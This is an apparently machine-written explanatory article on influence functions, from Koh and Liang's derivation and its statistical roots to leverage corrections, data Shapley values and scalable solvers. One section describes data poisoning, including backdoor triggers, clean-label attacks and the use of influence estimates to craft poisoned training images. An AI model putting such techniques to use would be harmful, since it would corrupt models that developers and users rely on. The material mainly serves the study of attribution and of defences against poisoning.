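# Influence functions: tracing predictions to training examples and crafting poisoned data

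## Training examples, learned parameters and poisoned data

In machine learning, an influence function estimates how a trained model's output would change if one of its training examples had counted slightly more or less. The estimate uses calculus and does not require retraining the model. Researchers use it to trace a prediction back to the training data, for instance to find the mislabelled photographs that cause an image classifier's errors. Someone who wants a particular wrong prediction can also use it to work out how to alter the training data, which is called data poisoning. Statisticians developed the idea for much smaller models in the 1960s and 1970s, and it reached modern machine learning in 2017.

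### A small classifier

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, illustrated their method on a small program that tells handwritten 1s from handwritten 7s. Each image is a grid of 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 brightness values, and is labeled +1 if it shows a 7 and −1 if it shows a 1. An image and its label form a training example, written z. Suppose there are 50,000 training examples.

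The model's parameters, θ, are a list of 784 numbers, one weight per pixel. To classify an image x, the program multiplies each pixel by its weight, adds the results to get a total θᵀx, and turns the total into a probability with the logistic function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). A total of 2 means an 88% probability that the image is a 7, and a total of −2 means 12%. Statisticians call this logistic regression.

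The loss, L(z, θ), measures how badly the model with parameters θ does on an example z. Here it is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct label. For an image of a 7, a total of 2 gives a loss of about 0.13, and a total of −2 gives a loss of about 2.13. Training is a search for the θ with the lowest average loss over all 50,000 images.

The search uses the gradient, a vector that gives the rate at which the loss changes with each parameter. In logistic regression, the gradient on one example is the image multiplied by a single factor, whose size is the probability that the model gives to the wrong label. If the model correctly classifies a 7 with 88% confidence, the factor is 0.12. If it misclassifies the 7 with the same confidence, the factor is 0.88, and the example changes the weights about seven times as much. At each step, the training program averages the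 gradients of a batch of examples and moves the parameters a short way in the opposite direction, which lowers the loss. It repeats this until the loss stops improving.

At the minimum of the average loss, the gradients of the 50,000 individual images are not zero, but they cancel out. How far the weights would shift if one image were removed depends on the curvature of the average loss, meaning how quickly its gradient grows as the parameters move away from the minimum. The Hessian, H, is the table of second derivatives that describes this curvature. It has one entry for every pair of parameters, which comes to 614,656 entries even for this toy model. A single unusual image can move the weights a long way in directions where the loss is nearly flat, but less where the loss rises steeply, because the gradients of the other images soon counteract the shift.

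The loss is completely flat in some directions. If a corner pixel is blank in every training image, its weight never affects the loss and could take any value. Practitioners handle this with regularisation, which adds to the loss a small penalty on the squared size of the parameters and so sets the useless weight to zero. The penalty also stops the weights from growing forever when the two classes separate perfectly. With it, the average loss is bowl-shaped, with exactly one lowest point. Koh and Liang include the penalty in L, so "loss" includes it too.

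A neural network also has parameters and a loss, but it may have billions of parameters, arranged in layers that each pass their output to the next. Its loss can have many minima, and training usually stops before reaching any of them. The final parameters depend partly on their random starting values and on the order of the examples. For a language model, a training example is a stretch of text, and the loss is higher when the model gave less probability to the words that came next.

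### Which examples is a prediction due to?

Suppose the trained classifier reads a clear 7 as a 1. According to Koh and Liang, most earlier work on explaining such mistakes treated the model as fixed and studied how it got from input to output, for example by changing the image and observing the prediction. They wanted to explain where the model came from. With the misread image as the query, the problem is to find the training examples responsible for the mistake. This field is usually called training data attribution. *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) defines it broadly as measuring how much single examples or subsets contribute to a model's predictions, behaviour or internal states.

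A training image's resemblance to the query is a poor guide to how much it affected the model's prediction. An image may look very like the query and still have almost no effect, because the model would have learned the same thing without it from many other similar images.

Leave-one-out retraining directly measures how a training example affects the model's loss on a query. We train one model on all 50,000 examples and another on the 49,999 that remain after deleting the example, then subtract the first model's loss on the query from the second's. A positive difference means the model does worse without the example, so the example was helping. Influence scores have the opposite sign because they describe the effect of giving an example more weight, so a helpful example has negative influence.

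This definition covers only the effect of removing one example while all the others stay. If the training set holds two copies of the same odd-looking 7, deleting either one may have almost no effect, although deleting both would have a large one.

Scoring every example in a 50,000-example training set by retraining without it takes 50,000 runs on top of the original. That is about 35 days if each run takes a minute, nearly six years at an hour per run, and 137 years at a day per run. The number of runs does not grow with the number of queries, provided there is room to store 50,000 finished models. Deleting every possible pair instead would take about 1.25 billion runs. Two neural network training runs on identical data also differ by chance, so detecting the effect of a single example may take several runs per deletion.

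Koh and Liang call retraining the model for each removed example "prohibitively slow". When they checked their estimates on a digit classifier with 55,000 training images, they retrained for only the 500 images with the largest predicted effects. The survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* notes that measuring influence exactly can also be provably hard in the worst case. Researchers are therefore interested in estimators, which give up exactness to avoid retraining.

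### Where the idea came from

Statisticians faced a version of this problem long before neural networks. The jackknife, which Hinkley (1977), in *Jackknifing in Unbalanced Situations*, credits to Quenouille and Tukey some two decades earlier, measures how reliable an estimate is by leaving out each observation in turn and recomputing. In a Bell Laboratories memorandum, *The Infinitesimal Jackknife*, Jaeckel (1972) observed that leaving out an observation amounts to giving it a weight of zero. He proposed giving it only slightly less weight than the rest and letting the difference shrink towards zero, which turns the recomputation into a derivative. For an estimate with one parameter, the memorandum already contains the ratio of a slope to an average curvature that the modern formula extends to many parameters. Jaeckel took the derivative's name, the "influence curve", from Frank Hampel's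 work of 1968. Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, described it as "essentially the first derivative of an estimator" and used it to study robustness, or how much a few bad observations can distort an estimate. For example, a single extreme value can shift an average by any amount but barely moves a median.

Regression analysts wanted the same thing for a more practical reason, which was to find the data points that a fitted line depends on. Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, measured how far the fitted coefficients move when one point is removed. Refitting without each point in turn would take n + 1 regressions for n points, but in linear regression an exact algebraic shortcut gives every answer from a single fit. Cook showed that an influential point need not be the largest outlier. In a standard data set on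 American employment from 1947 to 1962, 1951 mattered most to the fit, but 1956 fitted worst by the usual standardised measure. Cook and Weisberg (1980), in *Characterizations of an empirical influence function for detecting influential cases in regression*, extended the approach to groups of points, using cloud-seeding experiments as their example. Koh and Liang credit the general formula to the same pair's book, *Residuals and Influence in Regression* (1982). Neural networks have no exact shortcut like Cook's. In 2017, Koh and Liang reduced the computation enough to make an approximate version practical for image-recognition networks. They argued that it remained informative there even though the theory behind it assumes a loss shaped like a single bowl. Deng and colleagues date its use in deep learning from that paper.

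### Data poisoning

Data poisoning means altering or adding training examples to change what a model learns. The better-known attack alters an input so that a trained model makes a wrong prediction, but it leaves the model itself unchanged. A poisoned training example can in principle change every parameter, and therefore every later prediction.

*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) sorts attacks by the attacker's goal. An indiscriminate attack, which the paper calls "untargeted", aims to make the model worse in general, so that our classifier misreads more digits of every kind. In the extreme case, training never converges. A targeted attack aims to change the model's output only on chosen inputs. For example, the attacker may want one particular 7 to be classified as a 1 while everything else works as before.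 Targeted attacks are much harder to notice because the overall error rate hardly changes.

A backdoor attack depends on a trigger, a pattern that the attacker adds to some training examples and can later add to any input. If the attacker puts a small white square in the corner of some 7s and labels them as 1s, the model may learn to classify any 7 with a white square as a 1, while still classifying ordinary 7s correctly. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley et al., 2025) traces the poisoning of deep networks back to a 2017 experiment of this kind, in which researchers digitally placed stickers on stop signs in the training images. In text, the trigger can be a meaningless string such as "cf".

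The term "targeted" has no settled meaning. Fendley and colleagues report that in the literature on classifiers it often means steering the model towards a specific wrong label, as opposed to any wrong label. It can also mean that an attack is aimed at chosen inputs. This second sense matters more for influence functions, because an influence score always refers to a particular query.

Whatever the aim, the attacker has to decide whether to change labels. Label-flipping changes only an image's label, which a person looking through the data could spot. A clean-label attack changes the image and leaves the label correct. For example, a 7 with slightly altered pixels is still labelled as a 7 and still looks like one to anyone who checks. Sosnin and colleagues require only that the label stay the same, whereas Fendley and colleagues require that a human labeller would agree with it. Faint changes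 to the pixels satisfy both conditions. But swapping in a wholly different picture under the old label satisfies only the weaker one, and an example must meet the stronger one to get past human review.

### What an attacker knows and controls

Whether an attack works depends on what the attacker is assumed to know. Sosnin and colleagues assume the most generous case, usually called white-box: the attacker knows the training data, the model's architecture, the training settings and the parameter values at every step. This suits their purpose of certifying a limit on the damage that any attacker within given constraints could do, but it is a strong assumption for judging how dangerous an attack is in practice. Fendley and colleagues note that many researchers who publish data poisoning attacks assume knowledge of the victim's training procedure, partly to make their experiments feasible. The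 assumption matters especially for influence-based methods because they use the gradients and curvature of one specific trained model. An attacker without access to that model has to train a substitute and hope that the effect carries over.

Attackers differ in how much of the data they can change, as well as in what they know. An attacker may be able to alter only a few examples, and may have to keep every pixel close to its original value or may be free to replace whole examples. Sosnin and colleagues cite attacks that severely compromised a model's predictions by altering less than 1% of the training samples, which is fewer than 500 images in a set of 50,000. Attackers could plausibly get this kind of access when developers train on data posted by strangers. Hugging Face alone hosts more than 100,000 public datasets, by Fendley and colleagues' count.

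Some attackers also control the training procedure and give the victim a finished model that already contains the flaw. Fendley and colleagues call this model poisoning. It needs no influence function, because the attacker can train the model directly for the bad behaviour. Fendley and colleagues also say that almost all published work on poisoning language models inserts or substitutes text, and that hardly anyone has studied poisoning by deletion, even though leave-one-out retraining measures the effect of deleting an example.

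### The same prediction, put to two uses

An attacker who can change only the training data faces a worse version of the retraining problem. Sosnin and colleagues formulate the attack as a search through all permitted alterations of the training set for the one whose resulting model best serves the attacker's aim. Checking each candidate takes a full training run. Leave-one-out retraining has only 50,000 candidates, whereas an attacker who may brighten, darken or leave alone each pixel of one 784-pixel image has 3⁷⁸⁴, or about 10³⁷⁴. Sosnin and colleagues solve the search exactly, but only for small linear models.

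An attacker and a person explaining a prediction both need to predict the effect of changing the training data without making the change and retraining. Koh and Liang used their estimate in one paper both to find errors in datasets and to construct altered training images that a person could not tell from the originals. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolling* also lists detecting mislabelled data and crafting poisoning attacks among the applications of attribution methods. Someone explaining the misread 7 searches the existing training examples for those that did most to cause the error, while the attacker searches possible changes to the data for one that would cause it.

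## The influence of one training example on one prediction

Giving one training example more weight changes the average loss slightly and moves its lowest point. The influence function measures how fast that point moves as the weight increases, and how this affects the loss on a query. Koh and Liang use a standard derivation from statistics that needs only the condition for a minimum and the chain rule.

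### From extra weight to a change in loss

Write the average loss over n training examples as R(θ) = (1/n) Σ L(zᵢ, θ), and call the parameters at its minimum θ̂. Every example has a weight of 1/n in this average. Now give one example z an extra weight ε and train again. The new parameters, θ̂(ε), minimise

R(θ) + ε L(z, θ).

The gradient at a minimum is zero. With ∇ standing for the gradient with respect to the parameters, this means

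∇R(θ̂(ε)) + ε ∇L(z, θ̂(ε)) = 0.

This equation does not give θ̂(ε) directly, because the unknown parameters sit inside both gradients. But if ε is tiny, the new parameters differ from the old ones only by a small shift Δ. We can then replace each gradient by its value at θ̂ plus its rate of change multiplied by Δ. The rate of change of ∇R is the Hessian, H, so

∇R(θ̂) + HΔ + ε ∇L(z, θ̂) + ε ∇²L(z, θ̂)Δ ≈ 0.

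The first term is zero because θ̂ was already a minimum. The last term multiplies two small quantities, ε and Δ, so it vanishes faster than the others as ε shrinks, and the derivation drops it. That leaves HΔ ≈ −ε ∇L(z, θ̂). Dividing by ε and inverting H gives

dθ̂/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂).

The vector −∇L(z, θ̂) is the direction in which a gradient descent step on z alone would move the parameters. Multiplying it by H⁻¹ adjusts for the curvature of the average loss.

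The chain rule then turns a shift of the parameters into a change in the loss on a query q:

I(z, q) = −∇L(q, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂).

The result is a single number, which is negative if z helps. The expression is symmetric, so swapping the training example and the query does not change the number.

Removing z takes away its weight of 1/n, so ε = −1/n and the estimated change in the query's loss is −I(z, q)/n. A computer can invert H directly for a model with 784 parameters, but larger models need fast solvers that avoid building H.

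The last step of the argument works for any smooth function of the parameters, not only the query's loss on its correct label. Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, used the loss on the label the model predicted, so their scores explain the prediction whether or not it was right. The choice of function matters when, for example, a model with a squared-error loss predicts a query perfectly. The gradient of that loss is then zero, so every training example gets an influence of zero, even though removing some of them would change the prediction. Taking the derivative of the prediction itself avoids this problem.

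### The premises

The derivation depends on four premises:

1. The parameters θ̂ are at a minimum of the average loss, so that ∇R(θ̂) = 0.
2. The loss has second derivatives, so that H exists.
3. The average loss is strictly convex, with the shape of a single bowl, and curved in every direction at its lowest point. H then has an inverse, and retraining leads to the same minimum that the derivation follows.
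4. Removing one example is a small enough change for a straight line to describe both the shift of the parameters and its effect on the query's loss.

If the first three conditions hold, the derivative is exact, and the only approximation is in using an infinitesimal change in an example's weight to predict the effect of removing it entirely. Regularised logistic regression meets these conditions if training runs to completion, but deep networks generally do not. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) found in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* that influence estimates match the results of retraining well for logistic regression but poorly for multilayer networks.

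### Three points and a line

The fourth premise can fail even in a model with one parameter. Suppose we fit a line through the origin, y = θx, to the points (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 6), with the loss ½(θx − y)² on each. The best slope is the sum of the products xy divided by the sum of the squares x², which is 23/14, or about 1.643. The first two points lie on the line with slope 1, and the third lies on the line with slope 2.

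To estimate the effect of removing the third point, we need the gradient of its loss and the Hessian. The gradient is (θx − y)x = (4.929 − 6) × 3 ≈ −3.214. The Hessian here is the second derivative of the average loss, which is the average of x², or 14/3. Hence dθ̂/dε = 3.214 × 3/14 ≈ 0.689. Removing the point corresponds to ε = −1/3, so the slope should fall by about 0.230, to 1.413. Refitting the line to the two remaining points gives a slope of exactly 1, a change of −0.643, so the estimated change is little more than a third of the true one.

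| Point removed | Leverage | Estimated slope | Refitted slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1/14 | 1.689 | 1.692 |
| (2, 2) | 4/14 | 1.827 | 1.900 |
| (3, 6) | 9/14 | 1.413 | 1.000 |

The error comes from the term that the derivation dropped, ε ∇²L(z, θ̂)Δ. The third point pulls the slope upwards and also supplies 9 of the 14 units of curvature. When it is removed, the influence function accounts for the lost pull but still divides by the old curvature of 14, although only 5 units remain. In linear regression, the share of the curvature that a point supplies along its own direction is its leverage, h, and the true change is the estimate divided by 1 − h. For the third point, this gives the exact change, −0.230/(1 − 9/14) = −0.643. Cook's method uses this division as an exact shortcut.

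Lowering the third point's weight gradually also shows the error. At full weight, the slope of the line changes at a rate of 0.23 per unit of weight. The rate climbs as the point loses weight, reaching 1.8 just before the weight hits zero. The influence function uses the rate at full weight for the entire change.

For a query at x = 4 whose correct answer is 4, the fitted line predicts 6.57. The third point's influence on the query's loss is about +7.1, so the point is harmful. The formula estimates that removing it would lower the loss by 2.36, and the true drop is 3.31. This estimate is better than the one for the slope only because two errors partly cancel. The formula understates how far the slope moves, but it overstates how much each bit of movement lowers the loss, because the loss flattens out as the prediction approaches the correct answer. Whether a training point is harmful or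 helpful depends on the query. If the correct answer at x = 4 were 8, the third point would have an influence of about −3.9 and would be helpful.

### How much leverage matters in practice

In linear regression, the leverages of the training examples add up to the number of parameters, so the average leverage is the number of parameters divided by the number of examples. Nearly the same rule holds for logistic regression, where regularisation makes the average smaller. For the classifier with 784 weights and 50,000 training images, the average is at most 1.6%, and the formula is off by about that much for a typical image. Unusual images can have far more leverage than the average.

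The problem becomes serious when a model has about as many parameters as examples. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, trained logistic regressions on features that fixed programs had extracted from images, emails and sound recordings. One dataset had 2,048 features and only 1,800 examples. They removed between 0.1% and 5% of the training data, refitted the model and compared the real changes with the estimates. Plain influence estimates were usually too small. Multiplying each example's estimate by 1/(1 − h) brought them close to the real changes in nearly every case. For logistic regression, h is p(1 − p) xᵀH⁻¹x/n, where p is the probability that the model gives to one of the two labels for x. The correction reuses H⁻¹ from the plain estimate, so it adds almost no computation.

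Rubinstein and Hopkins also tested the removal of a single example. They added a mislabeled test image to the training set of a truck-versus-car classifier, then estimated how removing it would change the model's output for that image. The plain estimate again tended to be too small, and the corrected one was much closer.

The correction also explains the earlier observation that influence functions often get the sizes of effects wrong but their order right. The factor 1/(1 − h) is always greater than 1, so leaving it out makes effects look smaller than they are. If most examples have similar leverage, the estimates all shrink by about the same proportion and their order stays the same. In the three-point fit, the estimates rank the points correctly but make the third point 1.25 times as important as the second, when it is actually 2.5 times as important. On a cat-versus-dog dataset, however,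 Rubinstein and Hopkins found that the plain estimates ranked sets of examples wrongly, because the ratio of estimated to true effect varied widely with how the sets were chosen.

Keeping the dropped term in the derivation gives one step of Newton's method, a standard procedure for finding minima, starting from θ̂ and using the loss without the removed example. This step gives the refitted parameters exactly for least squares, but it is slightly off for logistic regression because the curvature changes with the parameters. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, derived how both errors scale for logistic regression on random data with d features, provided that d is much smaller than the square root of n. When one random example is removed, the Newton step's typical error in the parameters is of order d/n², ignoring logarithmic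 factors, and the influence function's is of order d^(3/2)/n². With 100 features, the influence function's error is roughly ten times the Newton step's. Removing one example moves the parameters by about √d/n in this setting, so the influence function's error is about d/n of the effect it estimates, which is again the average leverage.

### The formula for the digit classifier

For logistic regression the influence can be written out in full. With y = +1 for a 7 and −1 for a 1 as before, and without the small penalty term in the gradients, Koh and Liang get

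I(z, q) = −y_q y · σ(−y_q θᵀx_q) · σ(−y θᵀx) · x_qᵀ H⁻¹ x,

where x and y belong to the training image and x_q and y_q to the query.

The factor σ(−y θᵀx), which comes from the training image's gradient, is the probability that the fitted model assigns to the wrong label, so it is larger for more surprising examples. A 7 that the model misclassifies with 88% confidence has 88 times as much influence as a 7 that is equally similar to the test image but classified correctly with 99% confidence. A few outliers can therefore dominate what a model learns, while thousands of easy examples each have almost no effect. When Koh and Liang left this factor out, they greatly overestimated the influence of many training images.

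The factor σ(−y_q θᵀx_q) is the probability that the model assigns to the wrong label for the query. It is the same for every training example, so it changes the size of the scores but not their order. If the model classifies the query correctly with near certainty, all the scores are small.

The last factor, x_qᵀ H⁻¹ x, measures how similar the two images are. Without H⁻¹ it would be their dot product. The Hessian is the average of σ(θᵀxᵢ)σ(−θᵀxᵢ) xᵢxᵢᵀ over the training images, plus a term from the penalty. An image that the model considers equally likely to be a 1 or a 7 has a weight of 0.25, and an image it classifies with 99% confidence has a weight of about 0.01. Most of the resistance to a change in the parameters therefore comes from images the model is unsure about.

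### How a 7 can make another 7 harder to recognise

Koh and Liang compared influence with and without H⁻¹ on images of 1s and 7s, and found that with H⁻¹ many of the harmful training images had the same label as the query. If H⁻¹ were left out, every training image of a 7 would help with a query that is also a 7, and every 1 would hurt. Pixel brightness is never negative, so the ordinary product of two images is never negative either, and the sign of the influence would depend only on whether the labels agree.

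A made-up model with two pixels, A and B, shows how a training example can be harmful even when it has the same label as the query. Suppose that most training images light both pixels together, so that, up to a scale factor, the Hessian has 1s on its diagonal and 0.8 elsewhere. The query is a 7 that lights only A, written (1, 0). The training example is a 7 that lights A faintly and B fully, written (0.2, 1). Their dot product is 0.2, so the training example looks slightly helpful. With the inverse Hessian in between, the product is −1.67, which means the example is harmful.

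If the example counts for more in training, the weight on pixel B rises so that the model recognises the example better. This also raises the total for every image that lights both pixels, and the model already fitted most of those well. Training compensates by lowering the weight on A. The query has only pixel A to show that it is a 7, so the model becomes less confident about it. The harm depends on how the other images light the two pixels together, so comparing the two 7s alone would not reveal it.

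### Koh and Liang's checks against retraining

Koh and Liang tested the formula on three models, each further from the premises than the one before. The first was a regularised logistic regression with 7,840 parameters that sorts handwritten digits into ten classes. It satisfies the first three premises, so this mainly tested the size of the step. They picked a test image that the model got wrong, removed influential training images one at a time, and retrained. The predicted and actual changes in the test image's loss matched closely.

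They then tested a small convolutional neural network, a type designed for images, with 2,616 parameters. They used only a tenth of the digit data to make retraining practical. The network's loss is non-convex, and training had not reached a minimum even after 500,000 steps, since another 500,000 lowered the training loss from 0.14 to 0.12. The Hessian had directions of negative curvature, so they added a small positive number to its diagonal, a technique called damping. For the 100 most influential training images, the correlation between the predicted and actual changes was 0.86.

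They also gave a reason why unfinished training need not ruin the scores. If the parameters are close to a minimum but not at it, a Newton step has two parts: one continues toward the original minimum, and the other accounts for the extra weight on z. The first part is approximately the same for every example, so it cancels when we compare examples. The influence function captures the second part.

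A correlation of 0.86 is good evidence that the scores rank the most influential images in roughly the right order. It is weaker evidence about the size of the effects, because the correlation would be the same if every estimate were three times too small. The test also left out the differences that appear when a network trains from a new random start, because Koh and Liang restarted from the trained parameters and ran 30,000 more steps.

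The last model was a linear support vector machine trained to distinguish 1s from 7s. It uses the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − s), where s is the model's score multiplied by the correct label. This loss falls linearly until s reaches 1, then stays at zero. It has no derivative at the corner, and its second derivative is zero everywhere else, so only the regularisation penalty contributes to the Hessian. An example with s just below 1 has a full-sized gradient, but a tiny change in the parameters can move s past 1 and reduce that gradient to zero. The quadratic approximation doesn't capture this change, and the influence function considerably overestimated the effects of removing examples.

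Koh and Liang fixed the estimate by replacing the hinge with a smooth curve, t log(1 + exp((1 − s)/t)), which approaches the hinge as t shrinks. With t = 0.001, the curve is almost indistinguishable from the hinge but has a second derivative of 250 at the corner, so the Hessian depends on how close each example is to the corner. They used the smooth curve only to calculate influence and did not change the trained model. The estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the real effects of retraining under the original hinge loss when t was 0.001, and 0.91 when t was 0.1.

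Three years later, Han and colleagues carried out a rougher check on BERT, a language model they trained on 10,000 examples for each of two tasks. For each prediction, they removed the tenth of the training examples that supported it most, according to their influence scores, and retrained the model. Its confidence in the prediction fell by an average of 6.0% on judging the sentiment of a sentence and 11.6% on deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Removing a random tenth changed it by −1.7% and +0.1%. The examples chosen by score clearly mattered as a group, but because the experiment removed 1,000 at a time, it could not test the estimate for any single example.

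### Other measures of importance

Finding the training examples closest to a query, its nearest neighbours, takes much less computation than calculating influence, and for some models the two methods nearly agree. Koh and Liang trained two classifiers to tell dogs from fish and examined one picture of a fish that both classified correctly. The first was a support vector machine that compares images by their pixel distance. Its most influential training images were close to the query, and among these the fish were mostly helpful and the dogs mostly harmful. The second was a large pretrained network, Inception v3, with only its top layer retrained. Its influence scores were much less related to pixel distance, and some of the images that most helped it recognise the fish were pictures of dogs that a nearest-neighbour search would have missed.

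Cook's distance measures how far all the fitted parameters move when a point is removed, squaring the shift and scaling it by the statistical uncertainty of the fit. In the three-point example it is 0.02 for the first point, 0.58 for the second and 3.6 for the third. Because the measure doesn't depend on a query, the third point's value is 3.6 whether the correct answer for the query at x = 4 is 4, which makes the point harmful, or 8, which makes it helpful. Cook also gave a version for a single chosen prediction, but it too measures only how far the prediction moves, not whether it moves towards the truth.

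Self-influence uses the training example as its own query: I(z, z) = −∇L(z)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z). It is never positive, because giving an example more weight cannot make the model fit it worse. A large negative value means that the model would do much worse on the example if it had not trained on it, which is typical of unusual or mislabelled items. An example with a large self-influence may still hardly affect a given query. The size of I(z, q) is at most the square root of I(z, z) × I(q, q), so an example with a small self-influence can strongly affect a query only if the query's own self-influence is large.

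Lloyd Shapley proposed Shapley values in game theory in 1953 as a way to divide the proceeds of cooperation. Ghorbani and Zou (2019) applied them to training data in *What is your data worth?*, calling the result data Shapley values. If examples are added to the training set one at a time and the model is retrained after each, an example's data Shapley value is the improvement in the model's performance when that example is added, averaged over every possible order. Up to a constant factor, this is the only measure that meets three conditions: an example that never changes the performance of any training set gets zero, two examples that always contribute equally get equal values, and values add up when performance is a sum of separate scores. Calculating the values exactly requires training a model on every subset of the data, so Ghorbani and Zou estimate them from random orders.

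Leave-one-out retraining, which influence functions approximate, measures an example's effect only when it is added last. Leave-one-out scores and Shapley values differ most for duplicates. *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?* (2026) works through an idealised case in which the data come in several kinds and a model can handle a kind if it has been trained on at least one example of it. Suppose a rare style of 7 makes up 2% of the queries and the training set has two examples of it. Deleting either one changes nothing, so both have a leave-one-out score of zero. In a random order, each is equally likely to come before the other, and only the earlier one improves the model, so each has a Shapley value of 1%. In a smooth model, duplication shrinks the leave-one-out scores, but not to zero. If the point (3, 6) appears twice in the fit above, removing one copy lowers the slope by 0.14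 and removing both lowers it by 0.78.

The leave-one-out score and the Shapley value are both valid, but they suit different purposes. The leave-one-out score suits a developer who wants to know what deleting a training file would do. It gives an odd result when used to divide money among copyright owners. If two owners hold nearly identical data, both have a score close to zero, even if the model depends heavily on what they share. *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI* (2024) prefers Shapley values for this reason. But Shapley values also depend on what other people contribute. *Towards Data Valuation via Asymmetric Data Shapley* (2024) proves that if someone adds a complete copy of a dataset, the combined value of the original examples falls by half, although the trained model stays the same.

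## Computing influence in models with many parameters

The influence of a training example z on a query q is −∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z), and Koh and Liang point out two difficulties in calculating it. The first is building and inverting the Hessian H, which takes on the order of np² + p³ operations for n training examples and p parameters. For the digit classifier, with 784 parameters and 50,000 images, that is about 3 × 10¹⁰ operations, which a laptop finishes in seconds. For a model with a billion parameters, p³ is 10²⁷. A processor that does 10¹⁴ operations a second would need about 300,000 years for that many, and the Hessian would take up four exabytes of memory.

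The second difficulty is that every training example needs its own gradient. Computing gradients for a whole training set takes roughly as much compute as training on it once. Choe, Ahn and colleagues (2024) estimate in *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* that this often costs more than $1 million for a large language model.

### One inverse product per query

Nobody needs the whole inverse. The formula only uses H⁻¹ multiplied by a gradient, which is called an inverse-Hessian-vector product, and the order of multiplication decides how many of these products there are. Starting from the training example would take one for each of the 50,000 images. But H is symmetric, so we can start from the query instead and calculate

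s = H⁻¹ ∇L(q)

once. The influence of any training example is then −sᵀ∇L(z), a dot product of two lists of p numbers. Ten queries take ten inverse products, however many training examples there are.

### Solving for s without forming the Hessian

To find s, we solve Hs = v, where v is the query's gradient. Iterative solvers do this using only products of the form Ht, for vectors t that the solver generates. Such a product is the rate at which the average gradient changes as the parameters move in the direction t. Pearlmutter showed in 1994 how to calculate it exactly, without writing down H, in about the time it takes to compute an ordinary gradient.

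In logistic regression, one image x contributes p(1 − p)xxᵀ to the Hessian, where p here is the predicted probability. To multiply xxᵀ by a vector t, we can take the dot product xᵀt and then scale x by the result. This takes about 1,600 multiplications and avoids building a table with 614,656 entries. Over all 50,000 images, one Hessian-vector product takes about 400 times less work than building the Hessian.

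The method of conjugate gradients solves Ht = v by minimising the function ½tᵀHt − vᵀt. The gradient is Ht − v, so if H is positive definite, the function's minimum is at t = H⁻¹v. The method chooses the direction of each step so that it does not undo the progress of earlier ones. It reaches the exact answer in at most p steps, and often gets close in far fewer.

The calculation for the two-pixel model from earlier takes two steps. The model's Hessian H has 1s on the diagonal and 0.8 elsewhere, and the query is (1, 0). The first step goes from zero to (1, 0), and the second reaches the exact solution, H⁻¹(1, 0) ≈ (2.78, −2.22). Its dot product with the training example (0.2, 1) is −1.67, as before.

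Each step of conjugate gradients needs a pass through all the training data. Koh and Liang found it faster to use LiSSA, a method by Agarwal and colleagues that looks at one example, or a small batch, at a time. It rests on the series for a reciprocal: 1/h = 1 + (1 − h) + (1 − h)² + …. With h = 0.5 the running totals are 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on towards 2. LiSSA does the same with matrices, through the recursion

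rⱼ = v + (I − αH̃) rⱼ₋₁, starting from r₀ = v,

where H̃ is the Hessian of a randomly drawn batch and α is a scaling constant. After many steps, αrⱼ approaches H⁻¹v.

The series converges only if the terms shrink. With h = 3, the totals are 1, −1, 3, −5 and so on, growing in magnitude without limit. The usual condition for LiSSA is that α times the curvature is at most 1 in every direction, for every batch it draws. The curvature must also be positive, since a negative h makes 1 − h larger than 1.

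Meeting the condition can make the recursion very slow. Suppose the curvature is 1,000 in the steepest direction and 0.1 in the flattest. Then α can be at most 0.001, and each step removes only one ten-thousandth of the remaining error in the flat direction. Reducing that error to 1% of its starting value takes about 46,000 steps.

On the ten-class digit model, Koh and Liang averaged ten runs of 5,000 steps, with one image per step. This gave accurate estimates from 50,000 single-image products, fewer than the 55,000 images in the training set. A single run was noisier but still identified the most influential images. For larger models, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models* that neither LiSSA nor conjugate gradients gave usable estimates in a practical amount of time.

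### The Gauss-Newton matrix and damping

Both solvers need positive curvature, which a neural network's Hessian may not have. The usual remedy is to replace H with the Gauss-Newton matrix, G. A network's loss depends on its outputs, which depend on its parameters, so the Hessian is the sum of G and a remainder, R. G contains the curvature of the loss as a function of the outputs. R contains the curvature of the outputs as functions of the parameters, weighted by how much the loss changes with each output. Dropping R amounts to treating the network as linear in its parameters near the trained values.

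For example, a model with one parameter might have output θ² and loss ½(θ² − y)², where y is the correct answer. The Hessian is then the second derivative of the loss, 4θ² + 2(θ² − y), where the first term is G and the second is R. At θ = 1 and y = 1, the fit is perfect, so R is zero and G equals the Hessian. If y is 4 instead, G is still 4 but R is −6, so the Hessian is −2 and the solvers fail. For the losses in common use, G is never negative in any direction. In logistic regression, the total θᵀx is linear in θ, so leaving out R changes nothing.

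G can still have zero curvature in some directions, such as the one for the pixel that is blank in every image. Damping adds a small number λ to the curvature in every direction, so the matrix to invert becomes G + λI and its curvature is at least λ. Damping also speeds up LiSSA. In the example with curvatures of 1,000 and 0.1, setting λ to 1 cuts the number of steps from 46,000 to about 4,200.

Damping changes the scores, though. In a direction with curvature μ, the inverse divides by μ + λ instead of μ. With λ = 1, the contribution of a direction with curvature 10 falls by only about 9%, but that of a direction with curvature 0.01 falls to about a hundredth of what it was. Using G + λI also changes what the scores estimate. They now approximate the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF), which describes how the parameters respond to a change in the data while staying close to the trained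 model and its predictions.

### K-FAC: one layer, two small matrices

An iterative solver starts over for every query. K-FAC, which Martens and Grosse introduced in 2015 to speed up training, instead approximates G with a matrix whose inverse can be computed once and reused for every query.

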